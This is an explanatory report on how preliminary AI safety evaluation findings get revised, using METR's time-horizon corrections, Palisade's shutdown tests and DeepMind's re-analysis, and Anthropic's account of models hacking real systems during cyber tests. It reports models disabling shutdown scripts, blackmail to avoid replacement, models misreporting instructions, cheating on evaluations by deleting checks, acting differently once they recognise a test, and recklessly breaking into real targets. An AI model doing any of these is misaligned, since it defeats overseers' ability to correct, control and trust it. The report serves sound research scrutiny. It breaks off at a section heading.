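# Communicating preliminary AI safety evaluation findings that may later be corrected

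## What a preliminary evaluation finding is and how it can change

A safety evaluation tests an AI model for dangerous capabilities, or for behaviour that goes against its instructions or its developer's intent. Organisations that run these tests often publish a result while they still expect more data, checking or analysis that could change it. A result at that stage is a preliminary finding. A correction is any later statement that withdraws, narrows, broadens or replaces the finding.

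Provisional results are normal in science, and most interest only specialists. Evaluation results have a wider readership. Companies and governments rely partly on them when making decisions about releasing a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies.

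### What evaluators test

At its simplest, an evaluation is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the model's performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers the cheapest kind, in which software (often another language model) marks the answers. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, covers two years of testing that included more elaborate methods, such as having a model try to break into simulated computer networks and studying people as they attempt a task with and without a model's help. In one such study, non-experts who used AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The confidence interval, a range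 computed from the data to show how imprecise an estimate is, was 2.8 to 7.9.

Evaluators distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do when someone tries to get it to, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do. Self-replication, for example, is a model copying itself onto other computers. Success rates on the AI Security Institute's tests of that skill rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute knew of no evidence that any model had attempted it spontaneously. A newspaper could have reported that AI models were getting better at the steps of copying themselves, but it would have had no grounds to report that they were trying to.

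A propensity test must give the model a chance to misbehave. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) placed models as research assistants inside a simulated AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research. Two Claude models, made by the US company Anthropic, could tell these scenarios apart from real use when asked to. This makes any reassuring result harder to interpret, because a model may behave differently once it has recognised a test.

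A model's general ability is a poor guide to its behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' overall quality and a safety score, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls for both capability tests, to find out what harm is possible, and propensity tests, to judge how likely that harm is.

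### Why a failed attempt sets only a lower bound

Evaluators learn much more when a model completes a dangerous task, which shows that it can do at least that much, than when it fails. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from software security. In a first evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is software that supplies tools and breaks up the work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when it had several.

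A low token limit can also hide a capability. Evaluators usually cap the number of tokens (fragments of words) that a model may use on a task. The AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* shows how this cap affects a model's time horizon. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. For the strongest models on the institute's cyber tasks, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The wording of a question can also shift a score considerably, according to *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

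Repeating a failed test strengthens the evidence that a model lacks a capability, but slowly. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, treats "the model cannot do this" as a hypothesis to test. The evaluator chooses a success rate p₀ that would be worrying, runs n independent trials and counts the successes. A model whose true success rate is p₀ fails all n trials with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. Ten failures in a row therefore rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 takes 299 trials without a single success. Even then, the conclusion covers only the prompts, tools and budget of that test, and an attacker may have better prompts and tools or a larger budget.

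Successes can also mislead. A completed task is conclusive, as Barnett and Thiergart treat it, only if the model really did the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model may instead look up the answers online, delete the check that it would have failed, or find a solution file left in the test environment. The AI Security Institute built a monitor to count such cheating and described its counts as lower bounds, because the monitor may miss cases. One capability test accidentally produced a propensity finding when a configuration mistake made the test impossible to solve and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems.

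### Who publishes, and where

Developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their own models and report the results in a system card, which describes a model's tests and risks at release. Governments also test models. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 systems by the time of its trends report, some of them before public release. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments, closed in March 2026, on a draft CAISI guide, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

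Independent groups also evaluate models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit best known for its time-horizon measurements. Apollo Research tests mainly for deceptive behaviour, such as a model concealing its actions from the people overseeing it. Palisade Research is known for public demonstrations of dangerous capabilities and behaviour.

Their results appear in documents of very different weight. The table of sources in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists system cards and institute reports for the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a particular model misbehave. For results on agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, it lists institute reports and preprints. Blog posts are quicker to produce than any of these, and social media threads are quicker still. A thread can make a finding public before the full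 paper exists.

The publishers also differ in what they stand to gain. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the company whose model they test. It also distinguishes what evaluators should share with the public from what they should share with governments or the developer, since the details of a vulnerability could help an attacker. The public version of a finding is therefore likely to be the least detailed, and outsiders may find it hard to judge whether the finding will prove correct.

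### Four ways a finding changes

A later statement can change a finding in four ways. The examples are invented.

- Somebody fixes an error. A laboratory reports that a model solved 40% of a set of hacking tasks, then discovers that its grading script counted blank answers as correct and lowers the figure to 25%.
- Somebody finds more evidence. An institute reports three transcripts in which a model deleted its logs, and a search of the remaining transcripts turns up forty more.
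- A new explanation replaces the old one. Researchers report that a model copied its files to another server in order to escape, until a colleague notices a line in the task instructions that asked for a backup.
- A true result goes out of date. In March no model can complete a simulated attack on a power station, and in June a new model does.

The original claims differ in how accurate they were. The 40% figure was false when it was published. "Three transcripts" is still true as a minimum and misleads only a reader who took it for the total. In the escape story, the files did move, but the part that people would have repeated does not hold up. The March claim about the power station was correct.

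Something close to the power-station example happened in 2026. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model, which Anthropic had announced that April, could not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack centred on the control technology of industrial plant. The institute cautioned that this did not necessarily show weakness against such technology, because the model had got stuck on ordinary computer systems elsewhere in the simulation. The institute then received a newer checkpoint, a later version of the same model, which completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions are called Claude Mythos Preview, so a reader who remembered only that Mythos Preview could not complete the simulation now held a false belief, even though the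 first report was accurate about the version it covered.

A revision can have more than one cause. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two newer models then exceeded both trends. New models are a change in the world, but they also provide more evidence by adding data points to the fitted curve. The method also affects the estimate. With the larger token budget, the Institute found a trend about 60% steeper for models from the past year. The body of its trends report had also given 8 months as an upper bound, but the summary left out that qualification. The first estimate is therefore hard to classify as just an error or just out of date.

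### False claims and outdated ones

The distinction between outdated and false findings matters because most experiments on correction use claims that were never true. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* defines the continued influence effect as the tendency of information that people first receive as true, and later learn is false, to keep affecting their judgements. An outdated finding does not fit this definition. It does not need to be retracted, and readers need to remember when it applied rather than stop believing it. Logicians who study belief change also treat the two cases separately, with one operation for learning that the world has changed and another for learning that earlier information was unreliable.

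Psychologists have studied outdated information separately, mostly with short stories. *Can illustrating updated information help prevent the activation of outdated information?* (Schüler, Blinova and Frick, 2026) describes an example in which a character called Terry decides to buy an oboe, then changes her mind and buys a cello. Many readers correctly report afterwards that she bought a cello, but they still read a later sentence about the cello more slowly than people whose story had a cello from the start.

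Schüler and colleagues ran two experiments, with 322 and 357 participants, to see whether a picture of the updated fact would help. They timed responses to statements about the old fact, placing each statement just before or just after a sentence that referred to the new one. The pictures made no difference, but people responded faster after that sentence, which suggests that reading about the new fact had brought the old one back to mind.

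So a claim can linger in memory even if it was true when it was made. But these experiments measure how accessible a detail is in memory during reading, and no one had to make decisions that depended on Terry's oboe. Suppose an official once read that no model could complete a certain attack, and has since read that one can. The old statement may still affect the official's plans, but that inference goes fairly far beyond what the experiments measured.

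Anyone with an early result therefore takes a risk whether they publish it or wait. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. This dilemma is about when to act rather than when to publish, but policymakers cannot respond to a danger that evaluators have not disclosed. While evaluators confirm a result, the developer may release the model, or the result may become out of date. If they publish at once, the finding may need correcting, and the first version may still influence what people think of the model after they have read the correction.

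## Why first measurements move: two cases from METR

METR has revised two widely read results and has published enough to show how far each number moved and why. Its time horizons moved because METR changed its tasks and found a mistake in its code. Its trial of whether AI tools speed up software developers stopped giving a reliable answer because the developers came to rely on the tools so much.

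### How METR computes a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. It times skilled professionals on the tasks and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. Where METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a re-analysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, reports that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR introduced in January 2026 relied on such estimates. The AI model then attempts each task several times.

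METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 research note for METR, gives the formula:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- t is the length of the task in human working time.
- σ is the logistic sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.
- h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. When t equals h, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is 0.5.
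- β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls away as tasks get longer.

METR estimates h and β separately for each model, choosing the pair that makes the observed passes and failures most likely. The 50% time horizon is h. For any other success rate p, solving the formula for t gives h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with h = 4 hours has an 80% horizon of 1 hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. Because h and β are fitted together, an error in the slope β can affect both horizons.

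*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its estimates, explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. A 2-hour horizon also does not mean that a model has an even chance of completing every 2-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

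The choice of tasks matters a great deal, and repeated attempts at the same task add less information than the same number of independent attempts would. Across 26 AI models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. A version of METR's formula that treats the attempts as independent predicts about 60%.

### The mistake in the curve-fitting

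Until 3 March 2026, METR's code fitted h and β with a penalty that grew with β². Statisticians use such penalties, called regularisation, to stop a curve from following noise in the data. Here the penalty pushed β below its best-fitting value, so every curve came out slightly too shallow.

The penalty's effect on the 50% horizon depended on how strong the model was. A very capable model passes most of the suite, so its curve reaches 50% only near the longest tasks, where METR has little data. No task takes longer than 30 hours. For a strong model, a shallow curve reaches 50% at a longer task length than a steep one, which makes the horizon too long. Weak models' 50% horizons tended to be too short. When METR removed the effect of the penalty, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

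Barry found that, because of the same geometry, better results can lower a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, occasionally failed very short tasks. When Barry altered its record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. Perfect results on the easy tasks let the curve drop more steeply.

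METR added Opus 4.6 to its results page on 20 February, 11 days before the correction. On 25 February, still before the correction, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that the mood around the latest results had gone from "feverish to panicked".

Still, the error was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published. The previous Claude model, Opus 4.5, had an estimated 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Taking a full 20% off that estimate gives 3 hours 51 minutes, well inside the interval. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original time-horizon paper, wrote that he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

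However, the interval did not account for the possibility of such a mistake. METR computes its intervals by drawing tasks and attempts at random from its own data, fitting the curve again, and repeating this many times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks happen to be in the suite, but not whether the code is right. A wide interval can contain the corrected figure simply because it is wide. If the measurement had been more precise, a similar mistake could have left the corrected figure far outside the published interval.

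Having found one mistake, Barry went looking for other choices that could matter as much. Some mattered more. These are his estimates for Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's usual method, after the fix | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the human task times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Dropping the public tasks, about 15% of the total, cut the estimate by 40%, twice the largest effect of the coding mistake. The difference came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, including one on which Opus 4.5 had never succeeded and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. A model that had seen the public tasks in training would produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them.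 Barry suspects instead that a few tasks strongly affect estimates at the top of the range. For most other models, dropping the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%.

The noise adjustment is shakier. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. He then added more noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. He warns readers not to rely on the exact results. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate. Every figure in the table falls within that interval, though the last is right at the edge.

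### Which statements survived

METR had made a larger revision in January 2026 that did not stem from a coding mistake. It expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, repaired or removed some faulty ones, and switched to different testing software (METR, 2026). GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, so it was now estimating a slightly different quantity.

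The long-run trend barely changed. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 on both sets of estimates, although METR reused the old figures for the three earliest models. The doubling time for models released since 2023 changed more, falling from 165 days to 131. Over a year, that raises growth from a factor of about 4.6 to about 6.9.

So anyone who said in early 2026 that the best models' horizons were a matter of hours and growing exponentially did not have to correct that later. Quoting one model's horizon to the nearest hour, or comparing two models that were 20% apart, was much less reliable. Kwa had already made this point in January. He stood by the slope of the long-run trend, which he put at one doubling every six to seven months, but thought it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

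The trend is more robust because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. If every horizon were wrong by the same factor, the whole line would shift up or down and the doubling time would stay the same. At a doubling every 131 days, a 20% cut in one model's horizon equals about six weeks of progress, and a 40% cut about three months. An error that grew with task length would be more serious, because it would change the line's slope. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. Kwa reported a colleague's concern that systematic errors in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration during 2025.

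Some findings do not depend on the curve. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and pointed instead to 19 software tasks with estimated human times of more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Changing the regularisation cannot alter those counts, though the human times are often guesses.

In January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. In March, after the Opus 4.6 result and some striking demonstrations of large software projects, she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

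### What outside critics found

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rejects the benchmark altogether, objecting mainly to the human completion times. METR recruited its testers largely through its employees' professional networks and had times from only about three successful attempts per task. It paid the testers by the hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, although it also offered bonuses for speed. On a set of problems from METR's own software, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than the recruited testers. If the human times are too long, the AI models' time horizons are too long as well.

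METR concedes part of this on its results page. It says that its task times probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the testers know less about each task than someone who does similar work in their job. It suggests thinking of a new employee or a freelancer instead. The measurement can then stand, but "a task that takes a human five hours" means one that takes five hours for someone with as little context as a new employee or a freelancer.

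Witkin also argues that the trend is unreliable, since specialists might reduce the times for long tasks much more than for short ones. METR's confidence intervals cannot show whether this is right, because they are calculated as if the human times were exact. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but individual horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people.

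The same analysis also found a bias in the opposite direction from the one Witkin described. METR leaves out attempts in which people failed, and counting them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more capable people, which could change the doubling time. Witkin is therefore right that the intervals leave out something important. But his claim that the graph supports no meaningful conclusions goes too far, because the trend moved little in these tests.

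Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They let the data determine the relationship and found that tasks taking humans between about 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Their method also predicted results on unseen tasks better. Their estimates for some models in the affected range fell outside METR's 95% intervals, whereas estimates from Barry's alternatives had generally stayed within them. They did not dispute the exponential growth.

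By May 2026, few tasks in the suite could still challenge the best models, and METR added a notice to its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The change of tasks makes it hard to say whether Cotra's January or March forecast was closer, because she was predicting performance on tasks like the old ones.

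The November update included tasks that software cannot easily grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. But newer models had reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is also based on a gap between test tasks and ordinary work. It compares horizons at an 80% success rate with data that OpenAI and Google had released about work inside their companies. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated them through a separate index of AI capability, which adds uncertainty. The comparison is strong evidence against reading a horizon as the length of job that a company can hand to a model, but weaker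 evidence against the measurement itself, since METR had already reported that horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. For example, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than on software tasks.

### The developer-productivity trial

METR's other revised result came from an experiment with experienced open-source developers. Between February and June 2025, the developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with AI tools allowed or not allowed. Tasks took 19% longer on average when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) and others often round this to a 20% slowdown.

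The interval barely excludes zero. The data were compatible with anything from a slowdown too small for most developers to notice to one large enough to make the tools a serious waste of time. The result was also limited to early-2025 tools and developers who already knew their projects well.

METR began a second round in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, 10 of them from the original study, who worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it published the following results beside the old one:

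| Group | Change in task time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means tasks took less time. The central estimate for the returning developers moved 37 percentage points, from a slowdown to a speedup. But both new intervals include zero, and the returning developers' interval overlaps slightly with the original one.

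METR had a more serious reason to distrust the new numbers. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of participants told METR they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. The trial was therefore losing the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimate.

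METR had added to the problem by cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to accept the inconvenience. Developers also often switched to another task while an AI agent worked on the first, so they could not easily say how long the first had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

Random assignment could not fix this, because it makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks developers submit and cannot replace the ones they withhold. Asking developers how much time they save is no easy substitute, since METR's first study found such estimates quite unreliable. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

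The 2025 result may still be the best estimate for those developers using those tools, and none of this showed that it was wrong. But it was out of date as a description of AI tools in 2026, and METR had no reliable number to replace it. METR could give only a probable direction of change and a reason to think its own estimate was too cautious.

This is hard to summarize, and METR's own short version lost some of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, stated that early 2025 models "slowed down experienced open source developers", without giving a figure or interval. It then said the new data "suggests that more recent AI models cause material acceleration". The next sentence gave the main caveat, that the method was now unreliable. But in the full update, METR had based its belief that a greater speedup was likely on conversations with participants, and had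 described the trial data as "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

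## What a model did and why it did it: explanations that were revised

METR's corrections mostly changed numbers. When evaluators find that a model misbehaved, they often also say why, and that claim needs different evidence. Anyone who has the transcript can check whether a model edited a shutdown script. But an explanation implies something about what the model would have done under other conditions. If it edited the script because its instructions conflicted, it should leave the script alone once they no longer conflict. Testing that requires changing the instructions and running the model again, and evaluators sometimes publish before anyone has done so.

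The explanation also shapes what people expect next, which is one reason it can be hard to replace. A model that resists shutdown to survive would probably resist in many other situations, whereas a model that misread its prompt may only need a better prompt. In two cases from 2025 and 2026, the reports of what the models did mostly held up while the explanations changed. The new explanations made Palisade Research's shutdown tests look less alarming and a set of break-ins by Anthropic's models look more alarming.

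### Palisade's shutdown tests

In May 2025 Palisade reported in a social media thread that three OpenAI models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being told to allow the shutdown. Palisade had given each model a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, the model received a notice that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was running on. Some models then altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the maths.

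With the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", Codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown script in 12 of 100 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. Without that instruction, o3 did so in 79 of 100. The single o4-mini case is compatible with any rate from almost zero to about 5%. But the gap between 7 and 79 for o3 was large enough to show from the start that the behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

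Some readers objected that Palisade had given the models conflicting orders, because a model that lets itself be shut down cannot finish its problems. Palisade ran more experiments and published the results in July. One new prompt told the model to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". The most emphatic version added that this instruction should take priority over any other. Clearer wording reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. Codex-mini did so in 47% of runs with the "even if" wording.

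The 47% comes from a different set-up than the 12 in 100 from May, so it does not correct that figure. Palisade had made several small changes, which increased resistance. The largest effect came from moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, where a developer puts standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to give developers' instructions priority over users', so Palisade had expected this move to reduce resistance and could not explain the result.

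Palisade also concluded that it could not say for certain why the models behaved this way. OpenAI does not show customers its models' reasoning, so Palisade asked the models afterwards what they had done. Many admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish the task. One claimed to have followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when it had received the opposite instruction.

Palisade tested whether survival might be a motive. When it warned the models that the computer held their only copy and that they would "never run again", resistance to shutdown rose substantially in every model tested. When it asked them to let "the machine" be shut down instead of "yourself", resistance fell in o3 but not in the others. Palisade thought the models had probably recognised the "never run again" scenario as fiction, and it did not treat the increase as proof of a survival drive.

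### Google DeepMind's re-analysis

Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, who study how models arrive at their outputs, ran a similar experiment on their company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had built their own version of the test from Palisade's published transcripts. They also counted differently. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage, while the DeepMind team counted anything other than immediately asking for the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. A model that looked around its files before complying was therefore non-compliant. These were the results for Gemini, with 1,000 runs in each condition:

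| Instructions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told that a shutdown notice may come and that it must comply | 84% |
| Told that complying takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that it will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown notice sent only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last row is the control that the original test lacked. If Gemini had been avoiding shutdown as an end in itself, it should have resisted after the maths as well as during it. The team also read Gemini's reasoning in the runs where it did not comply. The reasoning was typically about how to finish the problems, or at least avoid losing the answers, and often about whether the notice was itself the puzzle Gemini was supposed to solve.

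The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. By the rule for repeated failures that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use, that result rules out, at 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.6% in that set-up. The team concluded that the models had been confused about which instruction took priority. It also concluded that the test had too many confounding factors to be good evidence of a drive to survive, but did not claim to have ruled out such a drive.

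In the re-analysis, the team also found strong resistance when it used Palisade's original prompts, and it agreed that the behaviour was a legitimate concern. But it disagreed about the kind of risk, arguing that the tests showed how unclear instructions can lead to accidents and did not show a model pursuing its own agenda.

### Whether ambiguity explains the results

Palisade's July experiments do not fit this explanation well. Some OpenAI models disobeyed an instruction that took priority over "literally any other instruction," wording that leaves little doubt about which instruction to follow. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's prompts in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than the DeepMind prompts.

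The team's wording changed two things, which may account for part of the difference. It specified which instruction took priority, and it told the model to keep asking for the next problem after the notice arrived. The researchers had added the second part because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. So the 100% figures show that some clear instruction is enough, but not that uncertainty about priority was the whole cause. "The models are very sensitive to wording" fits both groups' results better than "the instructions were ambiguous".

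Another possibility is that training had given the models a strong habit of finishing tasks. Palisade had suggested something like this, since models learn in training to get around obstacles. One reader tested it by rewriting Palisade's prompt as a scoring rule that gave the model points for the shutdown once a notice had arrived. In Palisade's tests, resistance had increased when the prompt warned that the model would never run again, but adding this warning to the reader's prompt did not appreciably increase it. That counts against a survival instinct, though the reader had tuned the wording on two of the models and advised caution about the results.

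One critic made a more basic objection, that the two sides were describing the same thing. AI researchers have long argued that systems with many different goals would share some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, because a system that is switched off cannot achieve anything. They call this instrumental convergence. On this view, a model that disables a shutdown script to finish some maths problems is already doing the worrying kind of reasoning. Its compliance with explicit instructions shows only that it gives obedience more weight for now. The critic doubted that developers could list every action like disabling the script in a prompt.

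One of the DeepMind researchers replied that it matters a great deal where the goal comes from. If a model resists shutdown only because of the task in its prompt, the prompt can also contain limits, and better models should follow them better. A goal that persists across sessions would be much more dangerous. The researcher also pointed out that the critic had expected resistance on theoretical grounds before seeing any results. Those grounds may be a good reason to worry, but they do not make this test strong evidence.

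The researcher has the stronger argument about evidence. If clear wording eliminates resistance, the test provides little evidence about a lasting preference for survival, though a weak preference could exist without showing up. The critic's point about danger still holds, because people will keep giving models unclear instructions. Evidence from other tests could also change this assessment. Another participant in the discussion cited an Anthropic experiment in which most models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement, even when they had no assigned goal that conflicted with the company's. Anthropic could not say how much of the blackmail came from self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the scenario.

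### Anthropic's first explanation

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. It had started looking for such incidents a week earlier, after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's network. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular, was misconfigured.

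Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then got into a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, identified the application as real, and stopped.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). It argued that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had, "arguably reasonably", believed it. The research model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target, and Anthropic took some comfort from this. The result was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but Anthropic cautioned that three isolated incidents were not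 a controlled comparison and that it would need more tests.

The July post already contained much of the evidence against its main explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems it reached showed the year as 2026, which was correct. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the company's systems were real, but never stopped because of it. Anthropic also wrote in the post that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of ideal behaviour.

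### How the explanation changed

Anthropic revised its account in two steps. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it attributed the incidents to an operational security failure and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models "may have" interpreted evidence so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also listed what it still did not know, including whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real.

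Anthropic published the full account on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It now called the two problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and said these instances were more serious than those in its earlier system cards. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It said it had made those claims because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

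| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Three, in six runs | Four, in seven runs |
| Overall cause | Closer to an operational failure | An operational failure that exposed misaligned behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | Believed that the package registry was simulated | Reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly |
| Opus 4.7 | Assumed that the real company was part of the exercise | The same, but it had not checked whether it had permission, which was reckless |
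| Research model | Stopped when it recognised a real target | The same, but stopping may have been lucky |

The September account mostly added to the July one. Anthropic still held that the break-ins would not have happened if the environments had been sealed off, and it still found no sign of a model pursuing goals beyond its assigned task. But it no longer treated the model's statement that it was in a simulation as showing that this belief caused its actions.

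Anthropic's replays also weakened the most reassuring detail it had reported in July, that the research model stopped after recognising a real company. When Anthropic replayed the model from the moment of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The model did stop in the original run, but Anthropic had used one run that happened to end well to suggest a trend.

Anthropic later found stronger evidence that newer models behave better, though with different models and a different test. In a simulated version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Since it was a simulation, Anthropic was wary of applying these rates to the real world.

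### How strong the new explanation is

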